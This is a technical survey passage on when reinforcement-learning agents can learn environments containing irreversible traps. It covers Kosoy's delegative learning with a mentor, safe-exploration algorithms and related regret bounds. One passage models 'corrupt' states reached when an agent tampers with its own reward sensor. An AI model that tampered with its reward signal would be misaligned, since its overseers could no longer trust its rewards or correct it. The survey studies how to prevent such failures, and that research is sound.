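Kosoy later proposed to make use of this freedom. Let the prior give hypothesis $h$ the probability $\zeta(h)$, let $\mu_h$ be the environment that $h$ describes, and let $\bar\mu$ be the single environment that we get by mixing all the $\mu_h$ with these probabilities. Write $V(\mu,\gamma)$ for the best discounted value in $\mu$. The lowest prior-weighted average of regret that any policy can achieve is

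$$\sum_h \zeta(h)\,V(\mu_h,\gamma) \;-\; V(\bar\mu,\gamma).$$

The second term is the reward the Bayes-optimal agent gets, and it depends only on the mixture. The first term is the reward of an agent that knows from the start which hypothesis is true, so it depends on how we split the mixture into hypotheses. A coarser split gives the informed agent less information, so it never increases the regret. If we merge everything into one hypothesis, regret is zero and there is nothing left to learn. Kosoy proposes looking for splits in between, where regret vanishes as $\gamma \to 1$ but the agent still has something to learn.

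In a constructed example, the agent first presses one of two buttons and then finds two levers. If it pressed the good button, one lever gives a reward of 1 per pull and the other gives 1/2. If it pressed the wrong button, both levers always give 0. Two independent fair coin flips determine which button is good and which lever is better. The table gives the average rewards in the limit of a very patient agent.

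| What each hypothesis specifies | Informed agent earns | Bayes-optimal agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good button and better lever | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good button only | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better lever only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The third split separates what the agent can learn from what it can't. One pull shows which lever is better, and the agent loses an eighth of a unit on average by trying the wrong one first. We can then ask how fast the agent learns about the levers, even though no agent can learn about the buttons in time. Kosoy expects a prior with traps to typically have many such splits, each representing some information the agent can learn.

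The agent behaves the same way in every row of the table, so the new comparison doesn't make it any safer. Even where its regret is zero, it presses the wrong button half the time.

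## Classes whose dangers can be studied before they are met

In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, an agent can only find out what a button does by pressing it, but many real dangers give some sign beforehand. For example, ice creaks before it breaks, and a climber can test a rope near the ground. An agent can learn a class that contains traps if it can always safely gather enough evidence about a trap before it has to choose, and if it knows how to interpret that evidence.

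### A warning before every trap

In a constructed example, a robot works on a floor of 100 squares. Each square gives a fixed reward per step, which the robot finds out by going there. Some squares contain a staircase that destroys the robot. Before entering a neighbouring square, the robot has to turn towards it, which takes one step. Its edge sensor then beeps if there is a staircase ahead. The robot can reverse every move except entering a square with a staircase.

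The stairs are in different places under different hypotheses, so the best route under one may be fatal under another. But the robot can turn in all four directions on each square it reaches, enter the new squares that cause no beep, and backtrack when none are left. This exploration takes at most 697 steps, and getting to the best square takes at most 198 more. The robot's regret is therefore below 900 for every possible layout, which is less than 0.001 per step over a million steps.

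More generally, suppose that the agent can recognize certain warning states, and that in a finite class of MDPs:

- outside the warning states, every action is safe in every MDP of the class;
- in each warning state, the agent knows some retreats, which are safe in every MDP of the class and include an optimal action for each.

An agent that always retreats from a warning never falls into a trap and still has an optimal action available in every state. A class of environments with this property is mutually safe, so posterior sampling learns it with total regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

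The class may be unlearnable if the retreats are safe but not optimal. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem with a "wait" button, a warning sign in front of the other two buttons would not help, because it wouldn't show which one is good.

The agent must also know what the warning means. In another constructed example, the agent comes to a new door at each step and hears a high or a low tone, each with probability 1/2. If it goes through a good door, it gets reward 1 and moves on. A bad door leads to a pit, where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent turns away from a door, it gets reward 0 for that step. In $\mu_1$ the high tone marks the bad doors, and in $\mu_2$ the low tone does.

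An informed agent earns $T/2$ on average. An uninformed agent can't learn the code by listening to tones, because they sound the same in both environments. It can learn the code only by entering a door, and the first door it enters is fatal in exactly one of the environments, where it learns the code too late to use it. Its rewards in the two environments therefore add up to at most about $T/2$, so its average regret is at least about 1/4 in one of them.

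The agent can learn the code safely at the first door if the tones mean the same there as at later doors and the worst thing behind that door is a shallow hole. Climbing out of the hole would take about ten steps.

### How many tests are enough

Most evidence is noisy, so suppose now that each look in the Heaven-or-Hell problem indicates the good button with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The agent takes an odd number $n$ of looks and presses the button that most of them indicate.

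By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by $\delta$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\delta^2}$. The majority is wrong only if the share of correct looks is below 0.5 instead of the expected 0.8, so

$$\Pr(\text{wrong button}) \;\le\; e^{-2n(0.3)^2} = e^{-0.18\,n}.$$

With $T = 10{,}000$ and 51 looks, this is about 0.0001. The agent loses 51 steps by looking and, on average, about one more by choosing wrongly, so its expected loss is at most about 52 steps, or 0.5% of the horizon.

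If each look is correct with probability $1/2 + \delta$, the same argument gives

$$R_T \;\le\; n + T e^{-2\delta^2 n}.$$

Taking $n = \frac{\ln T}{2\delta^2}$ makes the second term equal to 1, so regret is of order $\log T$. This formula gives the 51 looks above, and 77 for a horizon of a million steps. If each look were correct only 51% of the time, the agent would need about 46,000 looks for a horizon of 10,000 steps, which is impossible because it has fewer steps than that. For a million steps it would need about 69,000 looks, or 7% of its time.

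Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of error here. The exact probability that the agent is wrong after 51 looks is less than one in a million, and 25 looks would reduce the expected loss to about 29 steps. An agent that stops as soon as one button is seven votes ahead does better still, with about 12 looks on average and an expected loss of about 12 steps.

No method can improve on the order $\log T$. Any sequence of $n$ answers is at most $4^n$ times as likely in one environment as in the other. Suppose the agent takes at most $n$ looks and, in $\mu_2$, presses the good button $\alpha$ with probability at least 1/2. Then in $\mu_1$ it presses $\alpha$ with probability at least $4^{-n}/2$ and so loses about $4^{-n}T/2$. To keep this loss bounded as $T$ grows, $n$ must grow like $\log T$.

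The looks have to be truly harmless, because even a tiny fixed chance of destroying the agent would make looking a trap.

### Testing whether a class is learnable

Knowing beforehand whether an agent can study a class safely would be useful, but Kosoy notes that checking this is NP-hard, as is finding the Bayes-optimal policy. We can see why from the row of switches.

If some sequence of settings saves the agent in every environment, the class is learnable. Otherwise the agent's average regrets add up to at least 1 in the limit, so the class is not learnable. A fast test for learnability would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

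Much of the work on Bayesian reinforcement learning looks for approximations because exact solutions are intractable, as Arumugam and Singh note in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. Kosoy wants an approximation that guarantees a fraction of the Bayes-optimal reward close to the largest that any fast algorithm could guarantee. Its regret should be close to the best possible if there are no traps, and if the traps are small, it should lose only in proportion to their size.

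Another approach is to look for special kinds of learnable classes that a computer can recognize quickly. One such proposal is Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope". It dates from 2019 or later, since it mentions AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system that DeepMind presented that year.

### The expanding safety envelope

Each hypothesis $M_k$ comes with a set $F_k$ of state-action pairs, all of which must be safe in $M_k$. For each state, $F_k$ must also contain an action that is optimal in $M_k$ for all discount factors close enough to 1. $F_k$ doesn't have to contain every safe action.

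The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the pairs that belong to $F_k$ for every hypothesis it still considers possible. These are the actions it knows to be safe.
2. In each state, it chooses at random among these actions. If it reaches a state that has none, it has failed.
3. After a while, it settles into a set of states that it keeps visiting. It learns the transition probabilities there and discards the hypotheses that contradict them.
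4. With fewer hypotheses left, more pairs may belong to all the remaining sets $F_k$. The agent adds these to its known safe actions and goes back to step 2.

The process ends when the agent knows enough safe actions to act optimally or can't identify any more. It resembles Kosoy's sequence of ever stronger learners, but it has an exact rule for what the agent may do at each stage.

A constructed example has five states: Home, Post, Island, Field and River. The agent starts at Home, and its goal is to reach the Field, where it gets reward 1 per step forever. All other states have reward 0, and an agent that enters the River can never leave.

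Two bridges, left and right, lead from Home to the Island, and two more lead from the Island to the Field. One bridge in each pair is sound, and the other drops the agent into the River. The four hypotheses are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter gives the sound bridge at Home and the second gives the sound bridge on the Island.

The agent can also probe the bridges. At Home, probing takes it to the Post if the left bridge is sound and leaves it at Home otherwise. From the Post it can only go back to Home. On the Island, probing takes it back to Home if the left bridge is sound and leaves it on the Island otherwise. Let each $F_k$ contain all the actions that are safe under that hypothesis. If the truth is LL, the process runs like this:

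| Round | Hypotheses left | Known safe at Home | Known safe on the Island | States the agent keeps visiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LL, LR, RL, RR | probe | probe | Home, Post |
| 2 | LL, LR | probe, left | probe | Home, Post, Island |
| 3 | LL | probe, left | probe, left | Field |

In the first round, the agent reaches the Post, which rules out RL and RR. It can then cross to the Island, where probing takes it back to Home and rules out LR. An agent that makes each test only once, instead of acting at random, reaches the Field in six steps. An informed agent needs two, so the loss is four units. Under the other hypotheses the loss is no larger, so the class is learnable.

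The class is not mutually safe, since the best policy for LL leads into the River under RL. A posterior-sampling agent with equal priors never probes. It has a 1/2 chance of safely crossing each bridge it reaches, so it ends up in the River with probability 3/4.

If we remove the probe on the Island, the agent still learns which bridge at Home is sound and crosses it. Crossing is safe by definition, because an informed agent could go on to the Field. But on the Island, the agent no longer knows any safe action. To check whether the envelope works, we therefore have to consider where the known safe actions lead.

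Kosoy argues that a computer can do this in time polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it must track the sets of states in which the agent may settle. In the first round, these sets don't overlap, so there are no more of them than states. They could overlap in later rounds, but the computer can treat an agent that reaches one state of an earlier set as if it had reached the whole set. This simplification adds no new final outcomes, and every outcome it removes is better than some outcome that remains.

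A class that fails the check may still be learnable. Suppose we keep both probes and add a ferry from Home to a second island. This island has no probe and no way back, and the agent must again choose between a sound bridge and a fatal one. Taking the ferry is safe under every hypothesis, because an informed agent would know which bridge to take. An agent that chooses at random among the safe actions will sometimes take the ferry and get stranded, but a careful agent would never take it. The class passes the check if we leave the ferry out of the sets $F_k$, so the result depends on which safe actions we mark.

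### What is still open

Kosoy sketched the fast check but gave no regret bound, and asked what bounds hold for classes that pass. For a fixed finite class, a bound of order $\log T$ follows from the same reasoning as for the noisy looks. The envelope grows only when the agent discards a hypothesis, so with $N$ hypotheses it grows at most $N-1$ times. In each round, the agent needs on the order of $\log T$ steps to settle down and find the hypotheses that contradict its observations, with an error probability of at most $1/T$. Until it makes an error, all its actions are safe, so it loses only what it can recover.

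As with Hutter's crude policy, the constant in this bound may be huge because the agent explores at random. A more useful bound would show how regret depends on the number of states and the loss from recoverable mistakes, preferably for an agent that explores less randomly.

Kosoy's second question is what to do if the whole class fails the check. We could drop some hypotheses and keep the most probable set that passes. For the machine with a ruinous setting, suppose $M_1$ and $M_2$ each have probability 49%, and $M_3$, under which overloading is the best policy, has 2%. With all three hypotheses, the agent knows no safe action. Without $M_3$, it can learn to use setting 1 or 2. If $M_3$ is true, the agent loses 0.2 per step, so the prior-weighted loss is only 0.004 per step.

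With fifty hypotheses, there are about $10^{15}$ sets to choose from. Kosoy speculates that finding the best one may be hard, but that a fast algorithm may find one that is nearly as probable. This guess rests on an analogy with the unique games conjecture, which is about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Kosoy also wants an agent that discovers it has dropped the true hypothesis to do the best it still can, avoiding further traps even if it has already fallen into one.

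Kosoy has also sketched an agent that studies dangers partly by thinking about them. It can calculate what its prior predicts after any history, so it can search for useful simplifications of the prior without taking any risk in the real environment. One example is a small machine that keeps track of which actions are safe. The agent uses a simplification it can learn from whenever its current beliefs allow one. It doesn't need to know from the start that the whole class is learnable.

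### Mistakes that are nearly permanent

Kosoy suggests applying the same idea to "quasi-traps", mistakes that the agent can reverse, but only by losing a lot of reward. Standard regret bounds depend on the worst possible mistake, even if that mistake is easy to avoid.

In a constructed example, a machine is modeled as an MDP with ten states and two actions, and the agent can normally get from any state to any other in about ten steps. Pulling one lever breaks the machine, which then has a one-in-a-million chance of repair at each step, so the diameter is about a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's regret bound of $DS\sqrt{AT}$ guarantees nothing until it falls below $T$, which takes $D^2S^2A = 2 \times 10^{14}$ steps. If the agent knows from a label not to pull the lever, the relevant diameter is about ten and the bound becomes informative after 20,000 steps.

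Kosoy expects that treating such levers like traps would lead to much stronger bounds and to agents that learn from less data. In episodic problems, an agent might even learn within a single episode. The bounds also might not require the assumption that the agent can't stray far in a small set of states. They would depend instead on the number of ways to leave the optimal path that are hard or impossible to reverse.

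The optimism of UCRL2 and similar algorithms works if a disappointing result does little harm. Kosoy instead proposes that an agent be optimistic where finding out the truth would do little harm and pessimistic where it would do a lot. Kosoy thinks this may be a good enough approximation to Bayes-optimal behavior.

### Smoothness as a warning

In the bridge example, the agent knows in advance what each probe means. In research on "safe exploration", this knowledge usually comes from some regularity in the environment, which lets the agent judge an untried action by similar ones. In this research, a state or action is unsafe if it violates a given constraint, whether or not the damage is permanent. We can call such states and actions *forbidden* to distinguish them from traps.

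*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are forbidden. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value and is forbidden if that value is below a threshold $h$. The agent can measure the value, with noise, in the states it visits. Its starting set contains no forbidden states, and it can move between any two states in this set without leaving the set.

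The agent can draw conclusions about other states because the safety value changes smoothly. Between two states at distance $d(s,s')$, it changes by at most $L\,d(s,s')$, where the agent knows $L$. If its measurements show that the value at $s'$ is at least $l(s')$, then $s$ satisfies the constraint whenever

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; h.$$

In a constructed example, a rover drives along a line. The safety value is 3 at the start and falls by 0.5 per metre, so it reaches the threshold of 0 after six metres. The rover knows only that the value can't change by more than 1 per metre and that its measurements are accurate to within 0.1. At the start, it can infer that the value is at least 2.9, so it can safely drive 2.9 metres. A measurement there extends the limit to 4.35 metres, and measurements at each new limit extend it to about 5.1 and then 5.4. The limit approaches 5.8 metres, so the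 rover never reaches the threshold at six.

Smoothness alone would not keep the agent out of traps, because a crater may have a flat, allowed floor but walls too steep to climb. The algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore sends the agent into a state only if it has also found an allowed way back. Among the states whose measurements could enlarge the allowed region, it picks the one whose estimate is most uncertain. It computes this uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that narrows around each measurement.

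The main theorem shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters a forbidden state and, after a finite number of measurements, has identified every state that it can reach and return from under these rules, up to a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a crater in it. Within 525 measurements, the simulated rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, and it stayed out of the crater. The rover soon got stuck when it used a version that didn't check for a way back. The theorem doesn't cover the experiment, which used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. These margins were meant to keep the rover safe at each measurement rather than over the whole run.

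SafeMDP only explores, but afterwards the agent can plan the most rewarding route within the explored region. Whether this gives sublinear regret depends on where the reward is. If both buttons of the Heaven-or-Hell problem lead to states too far from the known region for the agent to judge their safety, it presses neither, so it avoids the trap but never gets the high reward.

### Practising on something similar

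*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces an algorithm for environments with random and unknown transitions. Its example is a tightrope walker, who can practise on a rope a few feet above the ground. The agent knows the rewards, and negative rewards mark the forbidden actions. But it doesn't know which other actions will lead to a state where every option is forbidden, as when a walker has lost balance but not yet fallen.

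The agent starts with a list of analogies. For two state-action pairs $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$, it knows a function $m$ that matches each possible next state of one pair to a next state of the other, and a number $e$ such that

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - P(m(s') \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\big| \;\le\; e.$$

In the two-rope example, $m$ matches each position on the low rope to the same position on the high one. If the ropes behave identically, then $e = 0$ and every step on the low rope is also evidence about the high one.

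The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The agent starts in a region that it knows to be free of forbidden actions and in which it can move around freely.
2. It can also move freely around the full safe region, which consists of all the state-action pairs from which it can certainly return to the start without a forbidden action.
3. Getting from one state to another within such a region doesn't take too long.
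4. The agent knows a number $p_{\min} > 0$ such that every transition is either impossible or has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$.
5. Whenever the agent could extend its known region by one action, each step of some way back has a close enough analogy, with $e \le p_{\min}/4$, inside the region it already knows.

Without the fourth assumption, no amount of practice could show that a fall is impossible. If a fall were possible and $p_{\min} = 0.05$, the agent would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of getting through 180 tries without falling. The fifth assumption ensures that there is always something to practise on. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may look too strong, but argue that without it the agent might get stuck and act suboptimally forever.

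The algorithm, ASE, makes an optimistic plan for reaching high reward. It follows the plan only if it has established that everything the plan might lead to is safe. Otherwise it takes the actions that would show whether the plan is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a forbidden action. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best policy for the full safe region is also at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

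Roderick and colleagues stress that this guarantee is stronger than keeping the risk small at each step, since a risk that never shrinks makes a disaster certain in the long run. Their bound grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so an agent with a long horizon $T$ can set $\delta = 1/T$ and keep its expected loss from disasters at about one unit.

Like asymptotic optimality, the second part of the guarantee measures the agent's performance from its present situation. A trapped agent could meet such a criterion, but this agent avoids traps as long as it stays in a region where it can always get back. However, it is compared only with the best policy for that region. In a constructed example, the agent gets reward 1/2 per step at home, and a one-way door leads to a room with reward 1 per step forever. ASE never goes through the door because it couldn't return, so its average regret against a fully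 informed agent is 1/2.

In two simulated games, ASE never reached a dangerous state, while three standard algorithms without a safety rule reached between 83 and 5,016 on average. ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than algorithms that Roderick and colleagues had modified to be safe.

### Asking about a danger without facing it

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) studies an agent that acts in episodes of $H$ steps. Between episodes, the agent can ask whether an action is forbidden in a state it has already seen, and it gets a correct yes or no. For example, a cleaning robot can stop at the top of a staircase and later ask its owner whether driving on would have been all right. Unlike some mentors studied elsewhere, the owner never has to step in while the robot is moving.

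The agent knows a set of possible rules for what is forbidden, one of which is correct. It also knows one policy that never breaks the correct rule, such as standing still. The *region of disagreement* is the set of states where the rules that fit all the answers so far differ about some action. Apart from the known safe policy, the agent uses only policies that all of these rules permit.

The algorithm, SABRE, seeks out unclear cases instead of waiting for the agent to meet them by chance. It gives the agent a temporary reward for reaching the region of disagreement by permitted means, then asks about the states the agent has seen there. Each answer removes some of the possible rules, so more policies become available. After $H$ rounds, the agent knows enough about the states it can reach to look for the best permitted policy for its real task.

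Suppose a slope is forbidden if it is steeper than some unknown angle between 0 and 45 degrees. If the agent can always find a slope near the middle of the uncertain range to ask about, ten yes-or-no questions narrow the range to less than 0.05 degrees. Bennett and colleagues note that numerical answers would let the agent extrapolate, whereas yes-or-no answers give it little information about slopes between the steepest one known to be permitted and the mildest one known to be forbidden.

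If its assumptions hold, SABRE is certain never to take a forbidden action during training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted one. Ignoring smaller factors and the complexity of the environment and the rules, the number of episodes grows at least like $H^4/\varepsilon$, but the number of questions grows only like $H^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least a hundred times as many episodes but only about three times as many questions.

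The theorem avoids the problem of return paths because each episode starts afresh. If a permitted action leaves the robot stuck under the sofa, the robot loses only the rest of that episode. Without resets, the same action could be a trap, and Bennett and colleagues' guarantee would not prevent it.

The starting knowledge can also come from a policy learned elsewhere. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl, As and colleagues, presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from policies based on a small amount of recorded data or an imperfect simulation. The agent explores optimistically to learn as much as it can about its environment. When it has to stay safe, it makes pessimistic assumptions and falls back on one of these policies. This combination is close to the principle Kosoy proposed, and it depends on having a fallback policy that still works outside the simulation.

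## Classes made learnable by a mentor, 2017 to 2026

An agent that can't study a danger beforehand may still have access to a mentor who knows about it. Suppose the agent in the Heaven-or-Hell problem can let the mentor make the first move, and the mentor presses the good button. The agent then earns reward 1 on every step in both environments, so its regret is zero. The buttons are as dangerous as before, but the class is now learnable because each hypothesis also specifies how the mentor behaves, and the mentor behaves differently in the two environments.

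### What the agent must believe about its mentor

In Kosoy's 2019 paper on *delegative reinforcement learning*, a hypothesis consists of a finite MDP and the mentor's policy in it. The agent has one extra action, "delegate". When it delegates, the mentor chooses an ordinary action, which takes effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both that action and the next state.

With a reliable mentor, the Heaven-or-Hell problem has two hypotheses. Under the first, the environment is $\mu_1$ and the mentor presses $\beta$; under the second, it is $\mu_2$ and the mentor presses $\alpha$. If the mentor can make mistakes, there is a third hypothesis, under which the environment is $\mu_1$ but the mentor presses $\alpha$. An agent that delegates or presses $\alpha$ loses everything under the third hypothesis, and one that presses $\beta$ loses everything under the second. The average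 regrets under these two hypotheses add up to 1, so the class is unlearnable again.

Some assumption therefore has to tie the mentor's behaviour to the environment. Kosoy assumes that the mentor is *$\varepsilon$-sane*, which means that in every state:

1. the mentor takes only safe actions;
2. with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

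Kosoy's 2017 version of the second condition is slightly weaker because it accepts any action that maximizes the first two terms of the expansion in powers of $1-\gamma$. Both versions require less than *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which requires the mentor's most likely action to be optimal.

The result needs both conditions. If the mentor pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, the agent's worst-case average regret would be at least 0.01, because the mentor's press is as final as the agent's own. (A mentor who only gave advice could make such errors. If the errors were independent, the agent could ask many times and follow the majority, as with noisy looks.)

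To see why the second condition matters, suppose the "wait" button with reward 1/2 is added and the mentor always presses it. Waiting is safe in both environments, but the agent learns nothing from it, and its worst-case average regret stays at 1/2. A mentor who presses the good button 1% of the time and otherwise waits is enough for the agent to learn. The agent delegates until the mentor presses the good button, which takes a hundred steps on average and loses about 50 units of reward, however long the horizon.

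### When the agent delegates

The agent uses posterior sampling in episodes of $L$ steps, as in mutually safe classes, and starts with equal probabilities for its $N$ hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it has worked out an optimal policy whose actions the mentor would take with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ if that hypothesis were true. At each step:

1. The agent looks up the action that is optimal under the hypothesis it has drawn.
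2. It checks whether the mentor would take this action with positive probability under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the agent takes the action itself. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs using the next state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\eta$.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an episode, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 for the rest of that episode, and delegates when no action passes.

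The agent checks an action using only its hypotheses about the mentor, so the check takes none of the mentor's time. If the true hypothesis is among those the agent still considers, any action that passes is one the real mentor would sometimes take. A sane mentor takes only safe actions, so that action is safe.

In a constructed example, a machine has three unlabelled buttons, and the operator must press one whenever the machine is free. One button keeps it running and gives a reward of 1 per step, one jams it for ten steps, and one destroys it. The agent considers all six possible assignments of these effects to the buttons. It believes the mentor, a poor operator, presses the jamming button 90% of the time, the running button 10% of the time, and the fatal button never.

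At first no button passes the check, so the agent delegates. If the mentor jams the machine, the agent can then identify the jamming button, but either of the other two might be fatal, so it delegates again each time the machine comes free. After nine jams on average, the mentor presses the running button, and the agent uses that button from then on. It has lost about 90 units of reward, less than 0.0001 per step over a million steps. The mentor acting alone would lose 0.9 per step. The agent does much better because it relies on the mentor only to find out which buttons are safe, and then chooses among those by their rewards.

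### How often it delegates and how much it loses

When an action fails the check, the drawn hypothesis implies that the mentor takes it with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, while some other hypothesis implies that the mentor never takes it. Both hypotheses have probability at least $\eta$, or the agent would have discarded them. Watching the mentor therefore helps to tell them apart. Kosoy shows that the expected information from a delegation is at least

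$$\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon-1}\big),$$

which is about $\eta\varepsilon/e$ for small $\varepsilon$. The same bound holds when the agent delegates because no action at all passes the check. In that case, whatever the mentor does rules out at least one remaining hypothesis.

The agent starts with $\ln N$ units of uncertainty, so dividing $\ln N$ by this amount gives an upper bound on the expected number of delegations. With ten hypotheses, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is about 6,000. This $\eta$ suits an effective horizon of a hundred million steps, so the agent delegates on less than 0.01% of them. The bound excludes the case where the agent discards the true hypothesis, which has a probability of up to 9% with these numbers.

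Averaged over the hypotheses, discounted regret is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar\tau}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The first three terms are familiar from mutually safe classes. The last comes from delegation. The proof counts an episode in which the agent delegates as a total loss of up to $L$ steps. Another factor of $1/\eta$ arises because the proof compares the agent with one that draws the true hypothesis for the current episode, which may happen with a probability of only $\eta$.

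With the earlier choice of $\eta = (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $L$ close to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, the delegation term is also of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Total regret is still of order $T^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $T^{1/4}$.

The constant is large because the bound for a single environment grows roughly like $N^{3/2}$. With ten actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\tau = 9$, and ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound for ten hypotheses guarantees something only when the effective horizon exceeds 460 million steps. For a hundred hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about $10^{15}$ steps. The diagonal argument extends the result to countable classes, again without a common rate.

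### Corrupt states and approaching disasters

Kosoy's 2017 version also allows *corrupt* states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable any more, for instance because the agent has tampered with the sensor that reports its reward. The mentor must never move from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one, and each uncorrupt state must have an action that maximizes the first three terms of the expansion and is certain to avoid corruption. The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single state whose reward is 0 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek them out. The regret bound is still of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$.

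A sane mentor has to be very capable if a disaster is already approaching. If the disaster strikes with probability $\delta$ on every step until someone prevents it, each wasted step loses a fixed share of long-run value. Wasting time is then a trap, so a mentor who takes only safe actions must already be preventing the disaster as well as anyone could. Kosoy acknowledged that this made the result unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that its operators can't.

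Kosoy later relaxed the condition by dividing the uncorrupt states into safe and dangerous ones. In safe states, the mentor must still be sane. In dangerous states, the mentor may lose long-run value at a rate of up to about $\delta$ per step. Let $\bar\tau$ now be the expected number of steps that the optimal policy needs to end the danger. If disasters typically arrive well within the effective horizon and $\bar\tau$ is much shorter than it, the agent's discounted regret is of order

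$$\delta\,\bar\tau^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}.$$

This is the usual bound on the total number of lost steps, multiplied by the risk per step. If we ignore $\bar\tau$ and the constants, an agent with a horizon of a hundred million steps loses about a million of them, so the guarantee is useful if $\delta$ is well below one in a million. An agent that never ended the danger would almost certainly meet the disaster if $\delta$ were well above one in a hundred million.

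In Kosoy's example, ending the danger requires typing a code of $n$ binary digits, and confirming a wrong code is fatal. The mentor types digits at random and deletes many of them, but can recognize the right code after typing it. If $n = 30$ and the chance of disaster at each step is $\delta = 30^{-5}$, about one in 24 million, the mentor needs on the order of a billion steps and almost certainly fails. An agent with a list of ten candidate codes can type each one and let the mentor decide whether to confirm or delete it. Even if the mentor confirms the right code only one time in ten, a couple of thousand steps are usually enough, and the risk of disaster during that time is about 0.01%.

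### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen, a co-author of the theorem that strongly optimal agents try everything, objected in a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post that its result seems to apply only to ergodic MDPs. Cohen had found a sentence in a proof that assumes, "without loss of generality", that the agent can reach every state from its starting state, because unreachable states can be discarded. Cohen wrote that discarding them might leave only one state.

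We can test this on an example from Kosoy's 2019 paper. In state $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $b$ takes it to $s_2$, where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the roles of $a$ and $b$ are swapped. The agent can reach both states from $s_1$, so we discard nothing. It can't return from $s_2$, so neither environment is ergodic or even communicating. A mentor who takes $a$ in the first environment and $b$ in the second is sane in both, so the theorem applies. After one delegation, the agent knows which environment it is in and has lost no reward.

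The objection fails because the sentence Cohen quoted requires a path from the start to every state but no path back, and it occurs only in the proof about corrupt states. The theorem also does not require the agent to stay where it can reverse every move. For example, a one-way door to an equally good room is safe, and both the mentor and the agent may go through it.

Cohen was right to question another sentence, which said that standard regret bounds apply only in the episodic setting. UCRL2's bound, for example, holds without episodes as long as the MDP is communicating.

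### Asking for outcomes instead of actions

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) let the agent specify a policy and request a *roll-out*, a sample of what happens when someone follows that policy. The roll-out doesn't change the agent's own situation. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, a one-step roll-out is enough to find the good button, even if nobody knows beforehand which one it is.

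Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, which they call "active regret", in a large class of MDPs with irreversible transitions, and it requests only about $\log T$ roll-out transitions. For a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\ln T$ is about 14, before constants. The number of requests has to grow with $T$ for the same reason that the number of noisy looks does in the Heaven-or-Hell problem.

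These rates omit a constant, $\gamma^*$, that depends on the environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains that $\gamma^*$ roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and that it makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs linear in the worst case. Roll-outs also require a way to try dangerous policies harmlessly, such as an accurate simulation. In surgery or spaceflight, the agent may have no such option and only a person who knows what to do.

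### Unfamiliar situations

If an environment has finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask its mentor about all of them. But a doctor or driver hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so an agent in their place has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues study when an agent can do this without disaster.

At each of $T$ steps, the agent faces a situation $x_t$, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. It either acts or asks the mentor, whose action then takes effect. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ causes no catastrophe in situation $x$. The agent never observes these payoffs. Their product over the steps is the probability of surviving all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

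This regret itself has to go to zero as $T$ grows, not just the regret per step.

To connect one situation with another, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some number $L$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In other words, what the mentor would do in $x'$ is nearly as safe in $x$ if the two situations are similar. (Here and below, $L$ is this constant and no longer an episode length.)

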